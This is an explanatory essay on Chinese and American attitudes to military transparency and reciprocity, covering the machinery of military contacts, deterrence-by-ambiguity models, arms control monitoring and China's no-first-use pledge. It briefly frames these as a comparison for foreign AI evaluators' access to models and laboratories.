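# Chinese attitudes to military transparency and reciprocity in exchanges with the United States, and what they suggest about AI evaluators and laboratory visits

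## How the US and Chinese militaries deal with each other

The US and Chinese militaries prepare for a possible war with each other, most plausibly over Taiwan, and they also meet several times a year. These meetings, which officials call military-to-military contacts, range from a defence secretary's trip to Beijing to three days of talks between naval officers about safety at sea. For most of the time since 1993, the two sides have argued over how much each should show the other. American officials complain that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), explain too little about their weapons and plans. Chinese officials answer that openness helps whichever side is stronger, and they object to American legal limits on what Chinese officers may see.

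### Who speaks for each side

The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party. The party's Central Military Commission, chaired by party leader Xi Jinping, commands it. The defence ministry is outside this chain of command. Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a survey for the research service of the US Congress, writes that the defence minister has no operational command of forces, oversees mobilisation and mainly deals with foreigners. The American defence secretary is directly between the president and the commanders in the field, and so meets a counterpart in Beijing who has a similar title but much less power.

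The gap has grown since Admiral Dong Jun became defence minister in December 2023. Earlier ministers sat on the Central Military Commission, but Dong was not given a seat there or in the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the South China Morning Post's *What will 2025 bring China’s defence minister Dong Jun and military diplomacy*. He still had no seat on the commission in February 2026, when Tran and Zhang (2026) published *Defense Minister Dong Jun Leading Contender for CMC Seat*. By then, Xi's purges had removed five of the commission's six military members. *From Pandemic to Purges* (2026), an article in the *China Military Studies Review*, links these losses to a drop in meetings with foreign military leaders. Port calls and joint exercises continued much as before.

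The Office for International Military Cooperation handles day-to-day business, arranging exchanges and coordinating the whole PLA's foreign dealings. Its earliest predecessor dates from 1951. In 2016 Xi's reorganisation of the high command placed it directly under the Central Military Commission, where it ranks 13th among 15 departments, as Sbragia and Allen explain in *Managing the PLA’s Military Diplomacy* (2022). The defence ministry has an office of the same name. Chinese press reports in 2016 described "one department with two brands", and as far as outsiders can tell the two are the same body, so foreign officers who think they are dealing with the ministry are probably dealing with the commission's staff.

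On the American side, the Pentagon makes the policy. (Its formal name was long the Department of Defense; the Trump administration uses Department of War.) Pacific Command, based in Hawaii, commands US forces in the region. It was called Indo-Pacific Command from 2018 until June 2026, when the Pentagon restored the older name (Simkins, *Fair winds, INDOPACOM*, 2026). The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the highest-ranking American officer, but advises the president and commands no forces. Congress has restricted what the PLA may see and requires a yearly report on China's military.

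The US and Chinese militaries have fairly settled counterparts for their talks, judging by the latest of those reports, the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), and a US government summary in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

| American official | Chinese official | Example |
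|---|---|---|
| Secretary of defense | Minister of national defence | Meeting in Singapore, May 2024 (Pentagon) |
| Assistant secretary for Indo-Pacific security | Director, Office for International Military Cooperation | Video call, May 2024 (Pentagon) |
| Deputy assistant secretary for China, Taiwan and Mongolia | Deputy director of the same office | Defence policy talks, January 2024 (Pentagon) |
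| Principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia | Deputy head of the office's Americas and Oceania bureau | Crisis communication talks, November 2026 (Newsroom America) |
| Head of Pacific Command | Head of a PLA theatre command | Video call, September 2024 (Pentagon) |

The calls between Pacific Command and a theatre command are the only contacts in which both officers command forces. The theatre commands are the regional headquarters through which the Central Military Commission runs operations. The Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, matters most in a crisis, yet its commander did not hold a bilateral meeting with the head of Pacific Command until late August and early September 2026. That date comes from *The continued resumption of China-US security dialogue sends multiple signals* (2026), an editorial in Global Times, a newspaper that the Communist Party controls.

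### The kinds of contact

Most contacts take one of six forms:

- Leaders visit. Donald Rumsfeld's trip to China in October 2005 was the first by a US defence secretary in five years. The PLA had long wanted it, Kan writes, because it would mark the full return of military relations.
- Officials and officers hold working-level talks. From 18 to 20 November 2026 the two sides met in Shanghai under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 accord on safety at sea and in the air. They went over the past year's encounters between their ships and aircraft and set an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency.
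- Warships call at each other's ports, if the host agrees. In November 2007 China turned the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* away from Hong Kong, where its crew had planned to spend Thanksgiving with their families.
- One side watches the other's exercises, or joins them. In 2005 the head of Pacific Command, Admiral William Fallon, said he would invite Chinese observers to American exercises, an idea then in dispute in Washington. By 2014 the Chinese navy was taking part in RIMPAC, the large multinational exercise that the US Navy leads around Hawaii.
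- Military colleges exchange staff and students. Officials from the PLA's National Defense University visited its American namesake in June 2024 for a research exchange.
- Commanders and ministers use telephone links. The PLA agreed to a hotline in November 2007, after years of American requests.

Military contacts differ in how much they reveal. A telephone call discloses nothing about weapons unless the caller chooses to talk about them. Anyone on the quay can see the hull and antennas of a ship in harbour, but only people the captain lets in can see its operations room. Exercises can reveal tactics, which is why the RIMPAC invitation worried some members of Congress. The Pentagon had itself reported that the PLA used combined exercises to learn from more advanced forces.

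### From arms sales to the talks of 2026

In the 1980s the two countries were partners against the Soviet Union. Harold Brown, then US defence secretary, went to China in January 1980 to prepare for strategic talks, exchanges and arms sales. President Reagan lifted the ban on arms sales to China in 1981. Sikorsky sold the PLA 24 transport helicopters, an unarmed version of the Black Hawk. The United States also agreed to supply torpedoes and artillery-locating radars and to modernise the electronics of Chinese F-8 fighters.

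The close relationship between the two militaries ended in June 1989, when the Chinese army killed demonstrators in Beijing. The United States suspended military contacts and arms sales, and Congress wrote the sanctions into law in early 1990. President Clinton reopened contacts in the autumn of 1993, but Kan judges that they never became as close again.

Relations then swung between good and bad. They were good in 1997–98 and again in 2000. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of a Chinese fighter with an American reconnaissance aircraft in 2001 each set them back. Contacts later broke down again after US arms sales to Taiwan and after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island in 2022. Xi and President Biden promised in November 2023 to resume high-level military talks, the shipping news site gCaptain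 reported. A year later, China's defense minister was again refusing to meet the US defense secretary.

Contacts in 2026 have been regular. Officers held maritime safety talks in Hawaii in May, and a Pentagon delegation attended the Xiangshan Forum, Beijing's annual security conference, in September. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". They discussed the subject in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Ten days later a journalist asked China's defence ministry whether the US defence secretary and the head of Pacific Command would soon visit. The spokesperson spoke of coordination "at different levels" and did not confirm either trip (Global Times, 2026).

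Each government tends to credit its own strength for the thaw. The *Global Times* editorial attributes Washington's interest in talks to a changing balance of power. The Pentagon promises a wider range of contacts and, in the same preface, says it will keep the president in "a position of military strength". Neither account explains the timing well, since the balance of power changes slowly and the talks have stopped and started many times.

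### Who controls what is seen

The two militaries sometimes mean different things by the same word. In June 2024 they held the first meeting of a Terms and Translations Working Group to sort out such differences. Kan gives an older example. When President Obama called for a "positive" relationship, the Chinese translation used a word that means "proactive".

Military transparency means giving other states information about one's forces, spending, plans or doctrine. A government can do this by publishing information or by admitting visitors. The usual American argument for transparency is that secrecy makes other states suspicious. Richard Lawless, a senior Pentagon official, told a congressional committee in June 2007 that when China does not explain its fast-growing capabilities, the United States has to assume they are meant for the most dangerous purpose they could serve. This argument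 holds only if the truth is more reassuring than what the United States would otherwise assume, which may not be the case.

Reciprocity is the expectation that access for one side will bring comparable access for the other. Both governments endorse it. The Pentagon describes its dealings with the PLA as "fair and reciprocal", and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results from Xi's visit, uses the phrase "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The difficulty is deciding what counts as comparable. If Chinese officers spend a morning aboard an American destroyer, it is unclear whether they owe the Americans a morning aboard a Chinese one or whether a visit to an infantry school would be enough. And if the American ship is ten years ahead of the Chinese ship, the Chinese side would learn far more from a like-for-like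 exchange.

A confidence-building measure is a step meant to reduce the fear of attack or the risk of an accidental clash, usually without a binding limit on arms. Some measures require transparency, such as an agreement to exchange data on troop numbers. Others require almost none, since two navies can agree on how their ships should behave when they meet without either learning how many missiles the other carries.

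Where governments do give information, they have four common ways of doing it, and these differ in who decides what the other side learns.

A declaration is a government's statement about its forces, spending or policy, such as a published defence budget. The government chooses what to include unless a treaty prescribes it, and readers have to trust the statement or look for other evidence.

A notification is a message about a particular event, such as a missile launch or a large exercise, and is usually sent beforehand. An agreement may specify which events require notification. The sender still writes the message, but a recipient with good satellites can often check whether the event took place as described.

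Foreign visitors see something for themselves, but the host chooses the place, the day and the people they meet. In November 2018 the Office for International Military Cooperation invited military attachés from nearly 60 countries to the defence ministry's peacekeeping centre near Beijing. Three years later it took attachés from nearly 70 countries to the Museum of the Communist Party. The attachés cannot have learned much about China's readiness for war from either visit. American hosts also choose what visitors see, partly because the law requires it. Section 1201 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000 restricts "inappropriate exposure" of PLA officers to certain operational areas.

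In an inspection, the visitors choose some of what they see. Under a treaty or other agreement, inspectors may enter certain kinds of site, sometimes at short notice, to count, measure or take samples. The host can negotiate limits in advance and shield equipment unrelated to the agreement, but it cannot substitute another site, such as a museum. China has accepted obligations of this kind, and the office that arranges tours for attachés also has a bureau for the country's duties under the chemical weapons treaty, according to Sbragia and Allen.

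A visit can reveal more than an inspection, because a host who wants to impress or deter may show a guest a great deal, while an inspector's rights may cover only one building. But a host can stop inviting guests whenever relations sour, whereas a government that refuses an inspection it agreed to breaks a commitment.

### The question about AI

China faces the same choices over artificial intelligence (AI), including whether to admit foreign evaluators to test its companies' models and whether to send its own people to American laboratories. An AI evaluator is a person or organisation, inside or outside the company that built a model, that tests it for dangerous abilities or behaviour. At the September 2026 summit the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither gives anyone the right to inspect models or laboratories.

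The military record is useful here because the same two governments have long bargained over access to things that each has reasons to hide, and Chinese officials have explained their reasons at some length. The comparison is weak in places, because companies build most of the leading AI models, whereas the PLA answers to the party alone, and because an evaluator can test a model over a network connection without visiting the laboratory.

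## The argument that transparency serves the stronger side

The usual Chinese defence of military secrecy starts from the difference in strength between China and the United States. Openness costs a weak country more than a strong one, Chinese officers and scholars say, so an American request that both sides be equally open is really a request for an advantage. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A strong state deters attack by displaying its forces.
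2. A weak state deters attack by leaving its rivals unsure what it has.
3. Disclosure shows an attacker where to hit the weak state.
4. A single standard of openness therefore has unequal effects, and the weaker state may fairly reject it.

### How Chinese authors put it

PLA strategists describe displays of strength as a means of deterrence. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2005 Chinese military text, lists parades, joint exercises and military visits as ways of "showing a disposition of strength to the enemy" (Kardon, 2010, *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*). According to the same book, a country may publicise its strategy and strength if conditions are suitable and no secrets leak.

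Lu Yin, a researcher at the PLA's National Defense University, applied this to the United States in 2009. She told a Chinese newspaper that "transparency is in favor of the strong, as deterrence", and that strong countries use it to press or even bully weak ones. *Military Transparency involving China and the United States* (Lu 2012), a paper for a conference in Berlin, adds that a weak country can deter by staying somewhat vague, and that it becomes less safe if a stronger one pushes it to reveal its capabilities to the same degree.

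Teng Jianqun, a research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, made a civilian version of the argument in *Strategic Transparency* (Teng 2012), an article for Beijing Review, a state-run English-language weekly. He argued that weaker countries "become even more vulnerable if their limited military resources are exposed". His main example was China's minimal nuclear arsenal. Publishing its details, he argued, would "invalidate that deterrent". The reasoning is that a rival who knows the number and position of a few dozen missiles might hope to destroy them all in one strike, but could not hope to destroy thousands that way.

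Teng also retold a story from *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a classic Chinese novel. The statesman Zhuge Liang, caught in a fortress with almost no troops, opens the gates. The enemy general suspects an ambush and withdraws. Teng used the story to illustrate how a weak state can protect itself by being opaque.

Kurt Campbell, who had run East Asia policy at the State Department, described the difference in similar terms in January 2014. He said that Americans deter by showing what they have: "Let's show you what we got and that will dissuade you." The Chinese, he said, deter by leaving the other side uncertain. He added that the PLA regards the American military as "the gold standard" and does not want to reveal its own limitations, according to the newspaper column *Inside the Ring* (Gertz 2014). Campbell attributed the contrast to strategic culture, but relative strength would explain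 most of it just as well, since the state with the best forces has the most to gain from showing them. Nor has the United States always shown what it has. As Teng points out, it developed the F-117 stealth fighter in secret, partly so that the plane would be a trump card in war.

### The argument in numbers

A small example shows when secrecy protects a weak state. Suppose that a government is deciding whether to attack a neighbour whose strength it does not know. It gains 10 if the neighbour turns out to be weak and loses 30 if the neighbour turns out to be strong. Write *p* for the chance that the neighbour is strong. On average, an attack is worth

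10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 10 − 40*p*

which is above zero only if *p* is below 25%. If the attacker puts the chance at 40%, an attack has an expected value of −6 and it stays at home. A weak neighbour is safe because, for all the attacker knows, it could be strong.

Suppose that the neighbour has to disclose everything. A strong neighbour is no safer than before, since nobody was going to attack it anyway, but a weak one is now attacked. The chance of war rises from zero to 60%, and the attacker's expected gain rises from zero to 6. So a government that would attack if it could has a good reason to campaign for transparency, and Chinese authors suspect Washington of something like this. Teng calls Western complaints "nitpicking" and says their aim is to contain China.

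The economist Joel Sobel analysed a more general version of this situation in 1992. In Baliga and Sjöström's summary of his result (*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, 2008), weak countries benefit from ambiguity because doubt protects them, and strong countries dislike it because it stops them from taking advantage of the weak. This result is close to Lu's position and shows that her reasoning is at least coherent.

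It works only under certain conditions, though. If the attacker thinks the chance of strength is just 10%, an attack is worth 6 and it goes ahead whether or not the neighbour keeps quiet. A weak state needs some reputation for strength before secrecy can help it. (Zhuge Liang had one. His opponent knew him as a careful commander who did not gamble.)

The attacker also has to be actually unsure. By 2007 the Pentagon was listing at least ten types of Chinese ballistic missile in service or development, and counted more than 900 short-range missiles opposite Taiwan. The PLA could not keep its rival in doubt about numbers like these. It had a better chance with things that were harder to observe, such as how well its crews would perform.

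Most importantly, the example assumes a government that would attack a weak neighbour. If the United States has no wish to do so, China gives up nothing by disclosing. A Chinese commentary on the website China US Focus accepts that Westerners think China is now too strong for anyone to attack, but says that China still worries about outside forces intervening over Taiwan or in its maritime disputes. That fear is reasonable because the United States does plan for a war over Taiwan. But China might well fire first in such a war, in which case its secrecy would have helped an attacker.

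### Mastro's study of Chinese writings

Oriana Skylar Mastro, an American political scientist, examined whether this reasoning is common in China or just the view of a few people who talk to foreigners. She evaluated over 100 authoritative Chinese sources and proposed what she calls the vulnerability hypothesis: rising powers tend to reject military transparency because it would make them more vulnerable. She found four strands of thinking that fit it:

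- The United States is inherently dangerous because it is a dominant power in decline.
- Transparency makes war more likely while one power is overtaking another.
- Transparency gives the opponent operational advantages.
- Only the strong can use transparency to improve deterrence.

The last two strands repeat the stronger-side argument, but the other two are about timing and give China a different reason for secrecy. A state that is weak today but growing fast may want to hide its growth, because a rival who saw it might act before it was too late. The Strategist's *PLA tries its hand at transparency*, an Australian commentary from 2014, similarly argues that a country that reveals it is weak but improving may provoke stronger states into undermining it. An outsider who sees only the secrecy therefore cannot tell whether a rising power is hiding weakness, strength or both.

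Mastro's study of texts shows that the vulnerability argument is widespread among the people who write about the subject, which makes it hard to argue that it is an excuse invented for foreign visitors. But the study cannot show that the idea causes the policy. Officers may keep secrets out of habit, or because the party controls information of every kind, and then explain the practice in respectable strategic terms. Mastro carefully describes the strands as "consistent with" her hypothesis, and they are also consistent with some rival explanations. Richard Weitz, an American analyst, suggests one in China US Focus' *Hagel’s Visit Highlights Greater Chinese Military Transparency*, where he writes that PLA commanders could use secrecy to conceal corruption and failings in their own units.

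Evidence about the PLA's behaviour would help explain its secrecy more than further texts would. If vulnerability is the main cause, the PLA should hide its weak branches more carefully than its strong ones, and should become more open as it gains strength. Habit or corruption would not obviously lead to either pattern.

### Silence can give the weak away

Weak states can't hide their weakness by staying silent if strong states can prove their strength. The strong states will do so, and everyone can then infer that a silent state is weak. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked this out in 1981, studying sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. The seller with the best goods proves their quality. The seller with the next best then has a reason to do the same, to avoid being lumped in with the rest, and this continues until only the sellers with the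 worst goods say nothing. Economists call this unravelling.

It does not start in the example above, because a strong neighbour is already safe at 40% and need not prove anything. But real governments do not know how bold their rivals are. Suppose a few possible attackers are bold, and would gain 30 by attacking a weak neighbour but lose only 10 by attacking a strong one. They attack whenever *p* is below 75%, so at 40% they go ahead. A strong neighbour now wants to prove its strength to deter them. Once every strong state does this, only weak states stay silent, so the cautious attackers strike the silent states too. If things worked this way, Washington would have concluded from China's secrecy that the PLA was weak.

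The result holds only if a strong state can prove its strength without much harm to itself. Suppose an attack would do damage of 20 to a strong neighbour, even though the neighbour would win, and one possible attacker in ten is bold. Staying silent then brings an expected loss of 2. If proving its strength would bring a loss of 5, because rivals could study its weapons and design countermeasures, the strong neighbour stays silent. Rivals can then no longer infer that a silent state is weak. In general, a strong state discloses only when disclosure would do it less harm than it expects from bold attackers who underrate it.

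Disclosure is often very damaging in military affairs. A government that proves it has a capable missile force by showing its launch sites also gives its enemies a list of targets. Teng's remark about a minimal nuclear arsenal describes the extreme case, in which the proof destroys the deterrent. Disclosure can hurt strong states too. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* models a state that would like to look strong while it bargains but weak if war breaks out, so that it can surprise its enemy. Such a state may pretend to be weak during the crisis itself. This helps defend the Chinese argument against unravelling, but it also weakens the claim that strong states deter by display, since they sometimes prefer to keep the advantage of surprise.

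Baliga and Sjöström found another way in which the unravelling can stop, even when inspections are nearly free and never wrong. In their model a big power faces a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. Inspectors can find out whether the weapons exist, but not whether the small power's leader is "crazy", meaning, for example, likely to share them with terrorists. The big power gets a benefit *a* from attacking. If the small power has the weapons, an attack costs an extra *c*, while leaving the weapons in place costs *d*. So the big power attacks an armed opponent when

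*a* − *c* > −*d*, that is, when *a* > *c* − *d*

and an unarmed one when *a* > 0. With an ordinary opponent *d* is smaller than *c*, and the weapons deter. If the big power decides that the leader is crazy, *d* becomes larger than *c* and the weapons invite the attack they were supposed to prevent. A well-armed small power may therefore keep quiet, because showing the weapons might make it look dangerous. In this model, a world in which nobody reveals anything and a world in which everybody reveals everything are both stable.

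This is close to China's position, except that the leader is ambitious rather than crazy. Weitz thinks Chinese leaders avoided drawing attention to their fast modernisation because they feared other countries would respond to it.

### Worst-case assumptions and arms races

The standard American objection, which Richard Lawless made in testimony in 2007, is that secrecy forces the United States to assume the worst. He gave the defence budget as an example. China had announced about $45 billion for 2007, while the Pentagon estimated $85 billion to $125 billion. Lawless called the gap "emblematic" of the wider problem (transcript in House Armed Services Committee, *China*, 2008).

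In the example, a rival who assumes the worst sets *p* at 100% and never attacks. So Lawless was partly describing deterrence by doubt. But such a rival also arms, which is a problem for China. Suppose the attacker buys enough new weapons to cut its loss against a strong neighbour from 30 to 5. An attack is now worth 10 − 15*p*, which is above zero for any *p* below 67%. At 40% it is worth 4, so secrecy no longer protects the weak neighbour. Deterrence by doubt can help a country for a few years and then leave it worse off.

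Secrecy can also be harmful in a crisis. Weitz gives the example of a government that puts its forces on alert as a precaution, while the other side mistakes the alert for preparation for an attack and decides to strike first. He adds that PLA secrecy might lead China's own leaders to overestimate what their forces can do.

Secrecy can lead to fewer weapons overall in Baliga and Sjöström's model, so its effect is less clear than the American objection implies. A small power that must reveal everything has a strong reason to buy weapons, because an opportunist will attack if it sees that the small power is unarmed. If the small power can stay ambiguous, doubt about its weapons gives it some protection even if it has none, so it may not buy any. The big power can also be better off, because it faces fewer armed opponents. But China does not look much like this small power. Its announced defence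 budget rose by 17.8% in 2007 and had been rising steadily for 15 years, so it was arming despite its ambiguity. An open China might have armed even faster, but there is little reason to think so.

Bitzinger (2014), a security analyst in Singapore, blamed both the United States and China for failing to make clear their strategic aims and how their forces are poised against each other.

### The Chinese replies

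Beijing immediately called Lawless's comments "irresponsible", according to AFP's *China Criticises Irresponsible Comments By Pentagon Official* (2007). Teng gives a fuller answer, saying that China spends about 1.5% of its national income on defence, against an international level of 3%, that it has published defence white papers every two years since 1998, and that it joined the United Nations system for reporting military spending in 2007. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that China discloses nothing, but a weaker one to Lawless, because he doubted the official figures on which the 1.5% is based.

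Lu's main reply is that trust has to come before transparency. Countries with good political relations trust each other, and countries that trust each other can safely be open. Americans usually hope instead that openness will produce trust. Lu recognizes that the Cold War is a difficulty for her view. The United States and the Soviet Union began serious talks on confidence-building measures after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when they trusted each other very little, and by 1992 European states had agreed on detailed exchanges of military information and inspections. She answers that negotiations came before the treaties, which she takes to show that trust came first. That doesn't really follow, because governments often negotiate with enemies, and Lu herself says that these arrangements helped to avoid accidental conflict while trust was lacking.

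She has a stronger argument when she says that equal openness would have unequal effects. Major General Luo Yuan, of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, made a related point in 2009 when he said that China relies on parades and exercises to show its forces, whereas the United States "practices transparency through wars". Foreign officers have watched American weapons in action many times since 1991. The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, so an enemy would learn more from a disclosure about its combat performance.

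But much American openness has little to do with deterrence. Lu's own paper describes the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, under which the Pentagon handles tens of thousands of requests, and Weitz credits Congress and the press. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* traces the Western attitude back to the belief that citizens have a right to check on public institutions. Such a system publishes failures as well as successes, including cost overruns, delayed ships and aircraft that cannot fly. The Chinese account of strong states showing off their strength does not explain these disclosures.

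China is also much stronger than Vietnam or the Philippines, so by its own reasoning it could safely be more open than they are. Yet Weitz found in 2014 that it published less about defence than many of its neighbours. A Chinese officer could answer that anything the Philippines learns will soon reach the United States, which is probably true. Still, the argument justifies some secrets far better than others. An enemy could use a launcher's location to attack it, but it is hard to see how a more honest defence budget would help an enemy choose targets.

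### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider a narrower case than general openness, in which a state lets a rival monitor it as part of a deal to limit arms. They argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why such deals are rare, because enough monitoring would catch any cheating. Such monitoring would also remove the need for the two sides to trust each other, which directly contradicts Lu. Since such deals are rare, something must make monitoring itself unattractive.

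In their model one state can arm secretly and the other watches for it. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when monitoring is better. A deal saves both sides the cost of arms or war, and *S* stands for the total saving. *G* is what new weapons would add to the arming state's position, compared with its position after a deal collapses, and *δ*, a number below 1, is the weight that both sides put on the next period. The arming state can be kept honest if

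*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the most a cheater can lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. New weapons cannot be hidden once they exist, so successfully building them ends the deal as surely as detection does. The condition sets a minimum for *τ*, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

Sometimes spies and satellites can provide this minimum without the arming state's help. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. When spies and satellites are not enough, the arming state has to admit inspectors or hand over information, and its rival learns more than whether it is complying. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also sees how to attack the base. The security requirement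 is the upper limit on openness, beyond which the watching state would do better to use what it has learned than to keep the deal. Suppose a deal requires at least a 60% chance of catching a cheat, but any chance above 50% would make the arming state unsafe. Then no deal is possible, although both sides would prefer one.

Other countries, including strong ones, have had similar objections to transparency. In 1932 and 1933 British ministers and admirals opposed inspections because their stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about showing the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials in the same period feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration asked the Soviet Union to accept inspections "anytime, anywhere" of sites connected with medium-range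 missiles, but later concluded that the United States could not accept its own proposal.

Iraq shows how badly the worst-case inference can fail. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the agency that protected him. The same agency also hid the weapons programmes, so inspectors could not investigate them without learning about his security. The CIA had already placed people in inspection teams and was supporting plots against Saddam. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded and overthrew him in 2003. Baliga and Sjöström had used Saddam as an example of deterrence by doubt, in which a leader wants his enemies to think he might be armed. Coe and Vaynman disagree, citing later research by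 Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for that theory and a good deal against it.

For China, two results of the model matter more than relative strength. The first is that a state with no deal stays closed, because it would get nothing in return for its information. American officials have mostly asked the PLA for openness without offering to limit American forces, and in this model any government would refuse such a request. The model also implies that inspections are riskier for a closed state. An inspector learns little new where a free press reports on the armed forces and private firms own the factories, but every visit reveals something extra in a state that publishes little and keeps its secrets on military bases. China is mostly a state like this, so its past secrecy makes each later step towards openness riskier.

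The missile negotiations of the 1980s ended in a treaty in 1987. American negotiators dropped their demand to inspect sites anywhere and asked for access to one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders changed their minds too. The Soviet military had resisted inspections for decades on grounds of security, but the Politburo looked into this and concluded that the generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence, and that inspectors would embarrass the army without changing the balance of power much.

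## Openness about intentions versus openness about forces

Chinese officials' second defence against the charge of secrecy is that China is already open about what it means to do with its forces, and that this openness matters more than disclosing how many missiles it has. This defence does not depend on China being weak. Major General Luo Yuan summarised the argument in *China to increase military transparency* (2007) as "intention plus capability equals threat." Neither makes a threat without the other, he wrote, and Chinese leaders have promised for generations that China will never seek hegemony. By October 2009 this was the official line. Kardon quotes a Chinese news agency report that openness about strategic intentions is "the most basic and important" kind.

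Luo's formula is closer to a product than a sum, because there is no threat if either part is zero. That gives no reason to put intentions first, since a country could reassure its neighbours just as well by having no weapons. Putting intentions first makes more sense among countries that are all well armed. British submarines could destroy American cities, but American officials don't worry about this because Britain has no wish to do it.

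Americans usually reply that a new leader or a crisis can change a government's intentions overnight, while forces take years to build. And even a government planning an attack would promise peace. But American officials do want to hear about intentions. When Lawless complained in 2007 that China had not explained its growing forces, he was asking what they were for, and he wanted an explanation he could check against the forces themselves.

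Kiselycznyk and Saunders (2010), in *Assessing Chinese Military Transparency*, define military transparency as information that lets other countries judge whether a state's forces fit its stated goals. Other countries can't make that judgment if the state discloses only its goals or only its forces.

### Telling the two apart

Openness about intentions means explaining policy and doctrine, such as what a government wants its forces for and when it would use them. Openness about capabilities means disclosing the number, type, location and performance of weapons and units. As a rough test, a statement is about intentions if leaders could make it false just by changing their minds, and about capabilities if somebody would first have to build, move or train something.

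A missile count measures capabilities, but it also gives some evidence of intentions, because a very small force could not disarm a large nuclear power.

A defence budget is harder to classify. Next year's total is a plan, so it counts as an intention under the test, but it reveals little about what the government will do with the money. *China's National Defense in 2010* (State Council Information Office, 2011) puts the 2010 budget at 532 billion yuan and describes defence spending as split roughly equally among personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. A reader could estimate roughly how fast the PLA might grow, but could not tell whether the equipment money was going on landing ships or trucks. Kiselycznyk and Saunders add that the official figures left out a good deal, including weapons bought abroad.

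Doctrine in a pamphlet for foreigners is purely a statement of intention. A secret training manual is also evidence of what a force can do, because soldiers practise the methods in it and cannot easily switch to others at short notice.

A launch notice involves openness about both intentions and forces. In September 2024 China told several countries that it was about to fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. The notice conveyed that China intended a test, not an attack, and the recipients could soon check this. They also learned when to watch, which helps anyone who wants to measure the missile's performance.

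### The promise not to go first

China's main evidence that it is open about its intentions is a promise that dates from its first nuclear test in 1964. It promises not to be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances, and never to use them against countries that have none. In January 1994 it sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty in which all five would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. Russia agreed to a mutual pledge with China that year. The United States did not, although in 1998 it and China declared that they would not aim nuclear weapons at each other. Kan calls that declaration symbolic and notes that neither country implemented it. China repeated its treaty proposal in July 2024 and said it would also accept a political statement.

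Washington has kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, partly for the sake of allies such as Japan and South Korea, which it promises to defend with them if necessary. Its 2002 nuclear review suggested that it might use them first against China in a war over Taiwan. American officials also remember that the Soviet Union promised no first use in 1982 and that Russia dropped the promise in 1993.

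Kulacki's *Chickens Talking With Ducks*, an article from the Obama years, describes the resulting talks, in which the two sides spent more than a decade without getting past the first item on the agenda. The Americans thought that anyone who took the pledge seriously was naive or lying. They suspected the Chinese negotiators of hiding the real policy and looked for franker people in the Second Artillery, the PLA's missile force. The Chinese blamed this disbelief on arrogance, and could not see why a country with much stronger conventional forces would refuse to make a promise that a weaker one had made.

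Vocabulary made things worse. Chinese diplomats and arms control experts use the word *weishe* for deterrence, but the Second Artillery uses it for coercion and uses *ezhi* for deterrence. An American reading a military text in translation could easily conclude that the soldiers had a more aggressive policy than the diplomats. Experts from both countries spent 18 months on a shared glossary and agreed on about 1,000 terms, but not on "limited deterrence", which some Americans believed to be the PLA's real doctrine.

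Kulacki's best evidence is a classified textbook for Second Artillery officers. Its 409 pages describe a small force, kept off alert, that fires only after an enemy has used nuclear weapons against China. The word "retaliatory" comes before every mention of a Chinese nuclear strike. Since the authors were not writing for foreigners, this is much better evidence than a public pledge. (It is also awkward for the claim that China is open about its intentions, because the document that best supports the pledge is one that China kept secret.)

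One less reassuring passage discusses "lowering the nuclear coercion threshold" during a conventional war, which means publicly naming the enemy targets that China might strike. If the enemy keeps fighting, the force is to finish preparing a retaliatory attack. Kulacki correctly points out that the text stops short of calling for a first strike. But a country that had used only conventional weapons would still face a nuclear threat and have to guess whether China was bluffing.

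Some Chinese officers have gone further in public. Major General Zhu Chenghu, a dean at the PLA's National Defense University, met reporters in Beijing in July 2005. If American missiles and guided weapons were aimed at targets on Chinese territory, he said, "I think we will have to respond with nuclear weapons." He counted Chinese warships and fighters as territory. He said China would prepare to lose every city east of Xian, and the Americans would have to expect to lose hundreds of theirs. He also said that the no-first-use policy covered only countries without nuclear weapons and could be changed.

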